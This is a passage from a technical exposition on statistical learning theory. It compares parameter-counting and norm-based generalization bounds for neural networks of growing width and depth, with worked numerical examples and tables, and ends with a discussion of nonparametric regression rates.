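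For sigmoidal units, the proven upper bound (WU)² grows much faster, as h⁴ with one hidden layer and h⁶ with several. Covering the weight space gives a C of order W times the logarithm of a Lipschitz constant, for both ReLUs and sigmoidal units. That logarithm also grows slowly with the width.

The Frobenius-norm bound of Golowich and colleagues does not contain h, so its C stays the same if the norms do. Keeping the norms fixed is a strong condition, however, because the weights must shrink as the network widens. At a Frobenius norm of 10, the typical weight size is 0.1 in a 100 by 100 matrix and 0.01 in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix.

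Random initialization does not meet this condition. The usual version of Kaiming initialization, a common scheme for ReLU networks, draws the starting weights of a unit with k inputs at random with variance 2/k. Each unit's weight vector then has a length of about √2 at any width, so a layer of h units has a Frobenius norm of about √(2h). The squared product of the norms is about 4h with one hidden layer and 8h² with two, so it grows at the same rate as the number of parameters. With three or more hidden layers it grows faster.

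The spectral norm of an h by h layer with this initialization is about 2.8 at any width, so bounds in which only the spectral norms multiply look more promising for wide networks.

### When a spectral-norm bound is smaller than the VC bound

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro worked out when their bound, which comes from adding noise to the weights, is smaller than the VC bound. They consider a ReLU network with L layers of h units, whose layers all have spectral norm s and Frobenius norm F. They also assume the product of the spectral norms is about equal to the margin. It cannot be much smaller, because no output can exceed this product when the inputs have length at most 1.

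Under these assumptions, and without logarithms, their bound has

C = L³·h·(F/s)²,

while the VC dimension is of order L²h². Their bound is therefore smaller when F/s is well below √(h/L).

For ten layers of 1,000 units, √(h/L) is 10. The ratio F/s of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix lies between 1 and √1,000 ≈ 31.6, and it equals 31.6 when the matrix is orthogonal. A matrix of independent random entries has a spectral norm of about 2√h times the typical size of an entry and a Frobenius norm of h times that size, so its ratio is about √h/2 ≈ 15.8, which is above the limit of 10.

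Widening the network at a fixed depth doesn't change how the bounds compare, because √h/2 and √(h/L) both grow in proportion to √h. With two or three layers, √h/2 is slightly smaller, but this difference means little because the comparison leaves out constant factors.

The condition holds if the weights have more structure. A matrix of rank r that stretches all r directions equally has a ratio of √r, so in the ten-layer example the rank must be well below 100. The ratio is also small if many units have nearly the same weights, or if only a few units have weights that are not close to zero. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro conclude that a norm-based guarantee can improve on the VC bound only if the weights have structure of this kind.

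The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky uses the sum b of the lengths of the units' weight vectors. The same calculation for this bound gives the condition that b/s is well below h/√L. If all the vectors in a layer have the same length, b equals √h·F and the two conditions coincide. If the lengths differ a lot, b is smaller than √h·F and the condition is easier to meet.

### Measurements on trained networks

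Training changes the random starting weights, so whether the bounds grow with width is partly an empirical question. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST. 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but the test error kept falling as they added more. A bound that explains this improvement should also fall with width. The norm-based measures did fall up to 128 units, but beyond that the Frobenius-norm measure rose again. The spectral norm also rose somewhat beyond 512 units.

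In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018), Neyshabur, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 32,768 units on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, without weight decay, dropout or batch normalization, and stopped when the training loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data.

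On both datasets, 128 units were enough for zero training error, and much wider networks had a lower test error. The widest CIFAR-10 network had about 100 million parameters for 50,000 training images. Its test error was lower than that of the network with 128 units, but its VC dimension bound is at least 256 times as large.

The bounds based on Frobenius norms rose with width because the random starting weights contribute more to the norm when there are more units. As the width h grew, the measured Frobenius norm of the hidden layer's weights increased, but the distance between those weights and their starting values decreased. The distance that each unit moved shrank faster than 1/√h. In narrow networks the trained weight vectors were almost orthogonal to the initial ones, while in wide networks they pointed in nearly the same direction.

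Neyshabur, Li and colleagues explain this by considering a network with infinitely many hidden units. Its random hidden layer already contains every possible feature, so training only has to adjust the output weights to select the right ones. The more units a network has, the less each one needs to change during training.

### A bound based on the distance from initialization

This led Neyshabur, Li and colleagues to a new bound for networks with one hidden layer. Let F₂ be the Frobenius norm of the output weights, D the Frobenius norm of the change in the hidden weights, and s₀ the spectral norm of the initial hidden weights. For a fixed number of classes and up to logarithms, the gap is at most of the order of

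F₂·(D + s₀) / (γ√n) + √(h/n).

The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky can also measure weights from their initial values, but it sums the distances that the hidden units moved. If all h units move equally far, this sum is √h times D. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues avoid the factor of √h by analysing the network one hidden unit at a time instead of one layer at a time. Each unit contributes the length of its outgoing weight vector times the distance its incoming weights moved, and the sum of these products is at most F₂·D.

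The term √(h/n) arises because the limits are chosen after training. The proof fixes two limits for each unit, one on its outgoing weights and one on the distance it moved. It then covers all combinations of these 2h limits so that the bound holds for every network. The term grows with the width, and for 32,768 units and 50,000 images it is 0.81 without any constants. The paper also has a version that removes the term for very wide networks by using other norms, which are about as small as the original ones when all units have similar weights.

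When they evaluated the bounds on the trained networks with all constants included, the other norm-based bounds first fell with width and then rose considerably. Their bound fell over the whole range, but it was smaller than the VC bound only above 1,024 units. At that width the CIFAR-10 network has about 3.2 million weights, or 63 for each training image, so the VC bound was vacuous well before the new bound became smaller than it. The new bound was vacuous too, since its capacity was still much larger than the number of training examples. The experiment therefore shows that a bound can move in the same direction as the test error without guaranteeing anything about the size of that error.

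### A bound below 1 for very wide networks

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained values below 1. They also study networks with one hidden layer, but allow any activation function with a limited slope. For a network with one output, let v_j be the output weight of hidden unit j and D_j the distance that its incoming weights moved during training. Their path norm is

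κ = |v₁|·D₁ + |v₂|·D₂ + … + |v_h|·D_h.

κ is never larger than F₂·D and can be much smaller. For example, if every output weight is 1/√h and training has moved only one hidden unit, F₂·D is the distance that unit moved, while κ is that distance divided by √h. The two are equal if all units move equally far and have output weights of the same size.

When inputs have length 1, the gap is at most of the order of κ/√n, up to logarithms, plus a term for the initial hidden layer. The proof splits the network's output into the output it would have with the initial hidden weights and the change due to training those weights. Hidden unit j contributes v_j·D_j times its change per unit of distance moved, so the whole change can fit random signs at most κ times as well as the best single hidden unit can. Choosing the best of h hidden units adds only a factor of about √(ln h), which is how the width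 enters this part of the bound.

The ratio of a unit's change to the distance it has moved depends on that distance, so Lei and Xie group the possible distances into ranges, each twice as long as the one before, and bound each range separately. They use a separate argument for units that have barely moved, because dividing by a tiny distance would cause trouble.

They tested the bound on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST, with 13,007 training images resized to 32 by 32 pixels, and on telling airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images. The widths ranged from 64 units to 262,144 on MNIST and 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The largest MNIST network had about 268 million parameters, or more than 20,000 for each training image. They compared the bound with seven others, including the VC bound and that of Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, with all constants included. Only theirs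 stayed below 1 at every width on both datasets.

This result is weaker than it may seem. With two classes of about equal size, a bound between 0.5 and 1 gives little information about the test error. Lei and Xie also stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Longer training would probably move the weights further from their starting values and increase κ. The theorem does not cover deeper networks.

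An invented example shows how the measures change with width. A network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of h units and one output. Each hidden unit starts with a random weight vector of length 1, and training moves it by 2/√h at a right angle to its starting direction. Each output weight is 1/√h, and the margin is 1. The table gives the main part of C, without constants and logarithms.

| Measure | h = 100 | h = 10,000 | h = 1,000,000 |
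|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 78,500 | 7.85 million | 785 million |
| Squared product of Frobenius norms | 104 | 10,004 | 1,000,004 |
| Squared sum of the distances moved | 400 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Squared path norm κ² | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared term for the initial hidden layer | 0.06 | 6.4 | 638 |

The Frobenius norms and the sum of distances grow in proportion to h, like the number of weights, but they start from much smaller values. Only the path norm stays constant, but Lei and Xie's bound also contains the term in the last row, which grows in proportion to h. They write that this term does not increase with width under Kaiming initialization, which is true if the variance of the initial weights is 2/h, the less common version of the scheme. If the variance depends on the number of inputs instead, the starting weight vectors have the same length at every width, as in the table,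 and the term does increase.

### Which norms must be limited

A better proof might remove the remaining dependence on width, but lower bounds show that this is impossible if the only limit is on the spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues proved that no bound on the Rademacher complexity can then be independent of the network's size. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues proved a sharper version for networks with one output. If the hidden layer and the output layer have spectral norms of at most s₁ and s₂, there are inputs of length 1 for which the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times

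s₁s₂·√(h/n).

This result requires as many inputs as hidden units, and at least that many training examples. It does not hold for networks without an activation function, whose complexity is at most s₁s₂/√n at any width.

*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) gives an example that shows why the activation function makes such a difference. The hidden weights form a 100 by 100 matrix whose entries are randomly 0.1 or −0.1, and its spectral norm is about 2. All 100 output weights are 0.1, so the output weight vector has length 1. The inputs are the 100 vectors that have a single 1 and are otherwise zero. Without an activation function, the squares of the 100 outputs add up to at most about 4, so a typical output is at most about 0.2. If the hidden units take absolute values, which a pair of ReLUs can do, every hidden output becomes 0.1 and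 the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs. With 10,000 units and inputs, hidden weights of ±0.01 and output weights of 0.01, a typical output is at most about 0.02 without the absolute values, but still 1 with them.

Lower bounds on the Rademacher complexity leave one loophole. The complexity grows with the size of the outputs, but a classification error cannot exceed 1, so the data needed for classification might still not depend on the width. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro close it by bounding the fat-shattering dimension. With enough inputs, networks with h ReLU units and spectral norms of at most s₁ and s₂ can shatter a number of points proportional to

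(s₁s₂/γ)²·h

with margin γ. The data needed therefore really does grow with the width if only the spectral norms are limited.

Limiting the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer is enough to prevent this. For one hidden layer, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro prove that C is then at most the squared product of the norms divided by γ², up to logarithms. This extends the result for ReLUs to every activation function that has a bounded slope and is zero at zero. Lei and Xie's lower bound shows that the Frobenius norm of the change since initialization is also the right measure of size for classes defined by that distance. Their proof changes the weights of only one hidden unit and does not use the others. That single ReLU can fit random signs at least half as well as a linear classifier whose weight vector has the same maximum length.

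The lower bound for spectral norms depends on the corner of the ReLU at zero. For sufficiently smooth activation functions, Vardi and colleagues prove a bound that depends only on the spectral norms and not on the width, but it can be very weak. For example, when the activation is the S-shaped error function and the output weights have length 1, the factor that replaces the spectral norm is 3.1 for a hidden layer with spectral norm 1 and about 27,000 for one with spectral norm 3.

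A spectral-norm limit is also enough for a convolutional layer with one filter followed by a linear output. C then grows with the number of patches that contain the same pixel, which is nine for a 3 by 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time. C does not grow with the number of filter positions, even though each position adds a hidden unit.

### In what sense parameter counting is worst

Limiting the product of Frobenius norms to at most F doesn't reduce the VC dimension of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, because scaling the weights down changes no labels. The VC dimension still grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, h. With the same limit, the number of points the networks can shatter with margin γ is at most of order (F/γ)², up to logarithms, for any h. So if the norms and the margin both stay fixed, parameter counting has the worst dependence on width. A better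 proof can't remove this dependence, because the VC dimension itself grows with h.

For narrow networks, parameter counting can still give the smaller bound. Both limits apply to the fat-shattering dimension, so we can use whichever is smaller. If F/γ is 1,000, the norm limit is about a million points. A network with 784 inputs has 785h weights, which is less than a million up to 1,273 hidden units. (Constants and logarithms would move this crossover.)

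For a fixed number of inputs d, the norm limit may also be too pessimistic. Vardi and colleagues show that networks with limited Frobenius norms can shatter at least about hd or (F/γ)·√d points, whichever is smaller. In the example, (F/γ)·√d is 28,000, far below the norm limit of a million. They leave open where between these two values the largest number of points the networks can shatter lies.

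In trained networks, the norms usually don't stay fixed. If we measure them from zero, the random starting weights alone make the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer grow like √h, and with one hidden layer C then grows at the same rate as the number of parameters. In the 2018 experiments, parameter counting gave the smallest of the bounds up to about 1,000 hidden units, and only the bound of Neyshabur, Li and colleagues kept falling as the networks became wider. The bounds of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro were also computed with the weights measured from their starting values, but they still rose because their main terms can be larger by a factor of √h.

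## Comparing the bounds when the network is made deeper

The VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers is of order WL, up to a logarithmic factor. If we spread a fixed number of parameters over more layers, it grows like L. If we add layers of the same width, W also grows in proportion to L, so the VC dimension grows like L².

The table applies the explicit layer-by-layer theorem to the running network and two 20-layer versions of it. The last column is the cap for 32-bit parameters, which depends only on W.

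| Hidden layers | W | Bound on the dimension | 32-bit cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 units | 88,701 | 3.86 million | 2.84 million |
| 19 of 51 units | 87,823 | 26.9 million | 2.81 million |
| 19 of 100 units | 260,401 | 75.6 million | 8.33 million |

Going from 3 layers to 20 multiplies L by 6.7. If the number of parameters stays almost the same, the bound grows by a factor of 7.0. If the width stays at 100, the bound grows by a factor of 19.6. This is less than the factor of 44 by which L² grows, because the first layer, which takes the pixels as input, has 78,500 parameters at any depth. Going from 20 layers to 50 at this width raises the bound to 401 million. This is an increase by a factor of 5.3, closer to the 6.25 by which L² grows.

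### One norm per layer

The spectral-norm bounds contain the product of the layers' norms, divided by the margin γ. Suppose that a network has L layers of 1,000 units, that every layer has spectral norm s, and that each weight matrix has rank 10 and stretches its ten directions equally. The squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm is then 10. If the units in a layer also have weight vectors of equal length, the bounds of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro have the same capacity,

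C = 10,000 · L³ · s^(2L) / γ²,

without constants and logarithms. The dimension is of order WL = 1,000,000 · L². For 20 layers, s = 1.1 and γ = 1, we get s^40 ≈ 45.3 and C ≈ 10,000 × 8,000 × 45.3 ≈ 3.6 billion, while WL is 400 million.

| Layers | WL | C for s = 1 | C for s = 1.1 | C for s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 million | 1.25 million | 3.2 million | 1.3 billion |
| 20 | 400 million | 80 million | 3.6 billion | 8.8 × 10^19 |
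| 50 | 2.5 billion | 1.25 billion | 1.7 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^39 |

The norm-based bound is smaller than the parameter-count bound at every depth in the table when s = 1, and elsewhere in the table only for five layers with s = 1.1. The two bounds are equal at a spectral norm of 1.35 for five layers, 1.04 for 20 layers and 1.007 for 50 layers. Even with s = 1, the parameter-count bound is smaller beyond 100 layers, because it grows as L² while the norm-based bound grows as L³.

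If the margin grows as fast as the product of the norms, the two cancel and the column for s = 1 applies at any s. But the product often overstates how much a network stretches its inputs. A wide layer with Kaiming initialization has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the product over 20 such layers is about a billion. Yet each layer leaves the length of a typical signal almost unchanged, because few signals point in the direction that the matrix stretches most.

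The Frobenius-norm bound can grow exponentially with depth even when every layer has spectral norm 1. A matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions, each by its own factor, called a singular value. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) points out that if each of the L layers has rank r and all its nonzero singular values equal 1, then each layer's squared Frobenius norm is r, and the bound requires a sample size of order r^L.

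With rank 10, this is 100,000 for five layers, less than the spectral-norm capacity of 1.25 million. For 20 layers it is 10^20, about a trillion times the spectral-norm capacity at that depth. Even with rank 2, it is about 10^15 for 50 layers.

### Whether the exponential growth is real

A network with a single unit in each layer shows that it can be. Let the first unit have a weight vector w of length at most s, and let each later layer multiply its input by s. The output is s^(L−1)·max(0, w·x). As inputs, take m vectors that each have a single 1 in a different place. If we set the matching entry of w to 2γ/s^(L−1) for label 1 and to 0 for label 0, the outputs are 2γ and 0, so the network γ-shatters the m points with thresholds of γ. The vector w is short enough as long as

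m ≤ (s^L / 2γ)².

For s = 2, γ = 1 and ten layers, this is 262,144 points, and each additional layer quadruples that number. All the weight matrices have rank 1, so limiting the Frobenius norms instead of the spectral norms gives the same result.

Golowich and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of networks whose weight matrices have bounded Frobenius norms can be as large as a constant times the product of the norm bounds, divided by √n. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of only about √L.

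These lower bounds do not limit the size of the network. In the example with one unit per layer, shattering 262,144 points requires inputs with 262,144 entries, and so at least that many weights. If the inputs have 784 entries, the same network can shatter at most 784 points, however large its norms are. In general, a class cannot γ-shatter more points than its pseudo-dimension, which is of order WL log W for ReLU networks. So the data requirement can grow exponentially with depth only if W grows exponentially too. For a fixed architecture, a norm-based bound of 10^39 reflects a weakness of the norm-based method.

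A second way around the lower bounds is to use more information about the data. Wei and Ma, in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, write that the exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable unless bounds consider additional properties of the training data. They suspect the problem arises because existing bounds use the data only through the margin. According to Ledent and colleagues, later bounds that measure the size of the hidden layers' outputs on the training data are much less sensitive to depth.

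### Bounds without an explicit depth

The example with one unit per layer also shows that depth alone need not increase the amount of data needed. Golowich and colleagues note that such networks compute the same functions as a single ReLU whose weight vector's length is the product of the layers' norms. The amount of data they need depends only on that product.

Golowich and colleagues extend this to wider networks by showing that a deep network must contain a layer of almost rank 1 if the product of its layers' Frobenius norms is at most R and the product of their spectral norms is at least Γ. The ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm is at least 1 in every layer, and the product of these ratios is at most R/Γ. If R/Γ is 10 and there are 100 layers, at least one layer has a ratio of at most 10^(1/100) ≈ 1.023. In that layer, the square root of the sum of the squares of the other singular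 values is at most 22% of the largest singular value.

Replacing that matrix by its largest direction therefore changes the output only a little. After the replacement, everything the later layers receive is a multiple of one fixed vector, so they compute a function of a single number. The whole network is then a shallower network followed by a one-variable function with a limited Lipschitz constant, and such a function adds little to the Rademacher complexity. Up to logarithms of n, the resulting bound is

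R · min( √(ln(R/Γ) / √n), √(L/n) ).

The first term contains no L, but it shrinks only like n^(−1/4). For R/Γ = 10 and 60,000 examples, it is the smaller of the two only for networks with more than about 560 layers. The condition on R/Γ is also severe. If every layer has two equal singular values, ln(R/Γ) grows in proportion to L, and the first term is never the smaller one for realistic n. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption quite restrictive in practice, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in each layer brings back a factor of 2^L.

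Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, need the Frobenius norm of the first layer only. Call its limit B, and let Λ be the product of the spectral norms of the other layers. They approximate the first matrix by one of rank about (ΛB/ε)², so that the rest of the network becomes a Lipschitz function of that many numbers, and then cover all such functions. The Rademacher complexity is at most ε if

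n ≥ (ΛB/ε)^(c(ΛB/ε)²)

for some constant c. Neither depth nor width appears, and the activation functions can be any that never magnify differences. But with ΛB = 2, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, n would have to be about 10^520. Treating the later layers as an arbitrary Lipschitz function makes an exponential unavoidable, because Magen and Shamir also construct a function of this kind for which the first layer alone can shatter exponentially many points.

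The bound also requires B to measure the first layer's weights from zero. If B instead limits their distance from a nonzero starting matrix, no size-independent bound of this kind exists, even when the starting matrix has a tiny spectral norm. In the counterexample, the starting matrix encodes which input the network receives, and changing one other entry encodes the labels of all the points. This construction needs a layer whose width is exponential in the number of points.

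Magen and Shamir give a second bound for activation functions that act on each unit separately. It does not depend on the width but contains the factor (ln n)^(3(L−1)). For L = 5 layers and n = 60,000 examples, this factor alone is about three trillion.

Sonoda and colleagues instead assume that the hidden layers' outputs stay within a bounded region, as they do with bounded activations or normalization layers. The product of Lipschitz constants then enters only through its logarithm. If layers can magnify differences by a factor λ above 1, the depth-dependent part of C is of order WL·ln λ. If no layer magnifies differences, it is at most of order W·ln L, with ln L in place of L. If every layer halves differences, a change in one layer's output shrinks by a factor of more than 1,000 over the next ten layers. At a given precision, only the last few layers then matter, and this part of C stops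 growing with depth.

Without a bounded region, the outputs can grow like λ^L, and the product of norms reappears in the bound. Normalization can therefore matter for the theory as well as for training.

### Measured values for ImageNet networks

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, tested a norm-based bound on ResNets trained on ImageNet. Their measure is the L¹ path-norm, which multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to an output and sums the products over all paths. A single pass through the network computes it. Lei and Xie's path norm instead uses the distance that each unit of a shallow network moved in training.

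The path-norm bounds the network's Lipschitz constant and does not change when we move a factor from one layer to the next. For plain layered networks, it never exceeds the product of the layers' operator norms, where a layer's operator norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its units.

Gonon and colleagues bound the expected generalization gap by the product of the path-norm, the loss's Lipschitz constant and a factor that shrinks like 1/√n. For n = 1,268,355 images, this factor is 0.088 for ResNet18 and 0.23 for ResNet152, so the explicit effect of depth is small. The bound would be informative if the path-norm were about 10 or less. The path-norm is 1.3 × 10^30 for ResNet18, and for ResNet34, 50, 101 and 152 it exceeds the 32-bit floating-point limit of about 3 × 10^38.

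The norm-based bound shrinks like 1/√n, so bringing it down to 1 for ResNet18 would take more than 10^58 times as many images. ResNet18 has about 11.7 million parameters, and if each is a 32-bit number, the finite-class formula gives a bound of about 10 on the gap in classification error. This is about 10^28 times smaller than the norm-based bound, but both are vacuous.

Part of the reason is that positive and negative weights largely offset each other in a real network, but the path-norm adds their absolute values. In a layer of 1,000 units with Kaiming initialization, the absolute values of the weights entering a unit add up to about 36, so each layer multiplies the path-norm by about 36 while typical signals keep their length. Gonon and colleagues also note that their proof allows every input to activate every path at once.

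Pruning sets weights to zero, which removes many paths. Repeatedly pruning the smallest weights of ResNet18 reduced its path-norm to about 10^17 after 19 rounds, and test accuracy was higher than the full network's for the first 11 rounds. Good accuracy therefore does not require a path-norm of 10^30, but even the pruned network's path-norm is about 16 orders of magnitude too large to give a useful bound.

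The path-norm that uses squared weights is only 250 for ResNet18 and 110 for ResNet34, but it reaches 8.9 × 10^10 for ResNet152. Gonon and colleagues consider bounds based on this norm worth pursuing, but their theorem does not cover it.

### Counting directions instead of units

Trained weight matrices often have a few large singular values and many small ones. Ledent and colleagues use this to reduce the parameter count. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank r is the product of a 1,000 by r matrix and an r by 1,000 matrix, so about 2,000r numbers describe it instead of a million. Their bound requires a sample size of order

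h · r · L²

up to logarithms. For 20 layers of 1,000 units and rank 10, this is 4 million, compared with 400 million for WL. The factor L² is the same as for the VC dimension at fixed width, so the gain comes entirely from replacing h² by hr.

Trained matrices rarely have an exactly low rank, so the full theorem divides the singular values by the largest one and replaces the rank with the sum of their p-th powers. When p is close to 0, this sum is close to the number of nonzero singular values, and when p is larger, the small ones contribute little. In exchange, C contains the product of the spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p + 2). For 50 layers of spectral norm 2, the product is about 10^15, but with p = 0.1 it multiplies C by only about 27. The bound holds for all choices of p at once, and p can differ between layers.

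One possible reason for low rank comes from the theory of linear networks, which have no activation functions. Penalizing the squared weights of L layers has the same effect as raising each singular value of the layers' product to the power 2/L and penalizing the sum. For 50 layers the power is 0.04, which comes close to penalizing the rank. Similar results hold for networks with activation functions only under specific conditions.

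Ledent and colleagues compare their result with an earlier low-rank bound that has fewer logarithms but contains a constant raised to the power L. They estimate that the constant is at least 11, so this factor exceeds 10^20 for 20 layers.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own complexity. As in the PAC-Bayes bounds, they start from a prior distribution over networks. The pointwise dimension of a network at precision ε is ln(1/p), where p is the total prior probability of the networks whose losses are within distance ε of its own. If the prior is uniform over K networks that are more than ε apart, this is ln K, as in the finite-class bound. A network surrounded by many similar ones has a smaller pointwise dimension.

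For fully connected networks, their simplified result is a gap of order

√( (1/n) · Σ (h_i + h_(i−1)) · r_i ),

where h_i is the number of units in layer i and r_i the effective rank of the signals entering that layer. The effective rank is the number of directions in which those signals vary enough to matter at the chosen precision. With 20 layers of 1,000 units and an effective rank of 10, the sum is 400,000, a thousandth of WL. Li and Xu describe this as removing the VC bound's explicit dependence on depth and replacing its width factor with an effective rank.

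Whether the second factor of L disappears depends on the Lipschitz constants of the later layers, which enter the full theorem in two places. First, they appear inside logarithms. If every layer magnifies differences by a fixed factor above 1, the logarithm of the product of these constants is proportional to L, and the second factor of L returns. Second, they determine which directions count. If the Lipschitz constant grows by a factor of 1,000 and each direction has half the variance of the one before, only about 20 more directions count. With the same growth, if the variance of the k-th direction falls like 1/k², then 1,000 times as many directions count.

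Li and Xu trained ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-10 and computed a measure they call the Riemannian dimension. They report the VC bound as W·L·ln W.

| Network | Parameters | VC measure | Riemannian dimension | Generalization gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 269,000 | 67 million | 8.8 million | 7.5 |
| ResNet-32 | 463,000 | 193 million | 10.0 million | 7.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 851,000 | 651 million | 5.2 million | 6.4 |
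| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million | 5.8 |

The Riemannian dimension fell as the ResNets got deeper, except for a rise at ResNet-32, and the generalization gap also tended to fall, whereas the VC measure rose 40-fold. However, the Riemannian dimension was larger than the number of parameters in every ResNet. Dividing its value for the deepest ResNet by CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 7, so the bound is vacuous even without its constants.

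The numbers are also not certified bounds. The version that needs only training data assumes that the training signals represent the important directions of new data, and Li and Xu leave open when this holds. They also replaced the local Lipschitz constants with the product of the later layers' spectral norms. Their theorems cover fully connected networks, and in a ResNet this product need not bound the Lipschitz constant because of the skip connections and batch normalization. If many of the norms are below 1, the product shrinks exponentially with depth, which may partly explain why most layers of ResNet-110 had an effective rank of 0.

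The fully connected networks, which have nine hidden layers and were trained on MNIST, allow a more direct comparison with norm products. Across seven widths, the spectral-norm measure was between 2 × 10^15 and 1.5 × 10^16, roughly a million times the VC measure. The Riemannian dimension fell from 64 million to 48 million as the number of parameters grew from 6 million to 115 million, and it was below the parameter count only for the widest network.

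### Whether parameter counting is worst for depth

The next table shows how C grows with depth at a fixed width, ignoring logarithmic factors, and how each bound depends on the size of the weights.

| Bound | Growth with L | Effect of the weights' size |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit parameter count | L | none |
| VC dimension, ReLU | L² | none |
| VC dimension, sigmoid (upper bound) | L⁴ | none |
| Cover of the weight space | L² | logarithm of the largest weight |
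| Cover of all functions of d inputs with a given Lipschitz constant | none | Lipschitz constant to the power d |
| Frobenius norms | L | squared product of the norms |
| Spectral norms | L³ | squared product of the norms |
| Low-rank layers | L² | product of the norms to a small power |

If the product of the Frobenius norms stays fixed relative to the margin, the Frobenius-norm bound grows more slowly with depth than the VC dimension of ReLU networks. But in a very deep network, this condition holds only if almost all layers have nearly rank 1 or the network's output becomes tiny. If the product of the spectral norms stays fixed relative to the margin instead, the explicit factor L³ alone makes the spectral-norm bound grow faster than the VC dimension, which grows as L².

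If the norms exceed 1 by a fixed amount and the margin does not grow enough to compensate, the norm-based bounds grow exponentially with depth, while the parameter-counting bounds grow only polynomially. For the measured ResNets and ten-layer networks, parameter counting gave bounds many orders of magnitude smaller than the products of norms did. For ReLU networks, then, parameter counting has the worst dependence on depth only when the norm products stay small.

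## Choosing a bound for a given purpose

A bound that is vacuous for a trained network can still be the best choice for another purpose. With 60,000 images, the pseudo-dimension gives a bound of 1.18 for the running example, but statisticians use the same quantity to find how fast errors can fall when the network grows with the data. It can also be used to prove that small networks cannot do certain things.

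### Regression with a network that grows with the data

In nonparametric regression, the statistician estimates an unknown function from n noisy examples, assuming only that the function is reasonably smooth. The statistician also chooses the size of the network. A network that is too small cannot approximate the function well, and one that is too large fits the noise.

Suppose the function has d inputs between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1. Place N grid points along each axis and interpolate linearly between the function's values at these N^d points. The error is then of order 1/N. A ReLU network whose depth depends only on d can compute the interpolation with W of order N^d parameters, so the squared error is of order W^(−2/d). At fixed depth, the pseudo-dimension is of order W log W, and with squared error the cost of having only n examples shrinks roughly like the dimension divided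 by n. The total is, up to a further logarithm, at most of order

W^(−2/d) + W log W / n.

The first term falls as the network grows and the second rises. Ignoring the logarithm, we find that they are equal when W = n^(d/(d+2)), and the total is then n^(−2/(d+2)). Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can achieve a faster rate for all such functions, so the rate from parameter counting is optimal here up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the result for 60,000 examples, without constants and logarithms.

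| Inputs | Best W | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 9,600 | 0.16 |
| 784 | 58,300 | 0.97 |

If the second term were √(W/n) instead of W/n, the squared error for one input would be 0.012, about 19 times larger. Depth does not change the rate. Deep networks that use bit extraction can reduce the approximation error to order (WL)^(−1/d), but their pseudo-dimension also grows like WL, so both terms depend on the same product and the best total is the same up to logarithms.

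The last row of the table shows that smoothness alone is not enough with many inputs. In *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that only a few inputs matter. Their method finds those inputs, then fits a network to them alone. They prove that it finds the right inputs when n is of the order of the square of the number of inputs. For Gaussian inputs, with an extra screening step, a far smaller n is enough. If only ten of 784 pixels mattered, the second row of the table would apply.

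*On the Dimension-Free Approximation of Deep Neural Networks for Symmetric Korobov Functions* assumes instead that swapping the inputs leaves the function unchanged and that its mixed second derivatives are square-integrable. The approximation error of a network of m blocks is then of order 1/m for any number of inputs d. Balancing m^(−2) against m/n, where the n examples are noisy values of the function's gradient, gives a squared error of order n^(−2/3) up to logarithms, the same as for one input in the table. But m must be at least of order 2^(d−1). With 20 inputs, that is about half a million blocks, and the balance n = m³ then requires more than 10^17 examples.

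These calculations also assume that training finds the best-fitting network of the chosen size. They are useful for choosing how W should grow with n, but not for certifying a particular network.

### Proving that small networks cannot approximate a class of functions

If ten of the running network's pixels vary between 0 and 1 and the others are set to 0, dividing each of the ten axes into five equal parts gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, small cubes. On each cube, a function can either have a cone-shaped bump of height 0.1 and radius 0.1 at the center or be 0 throughout. The bumps do not overlap, and every choice of bumps gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

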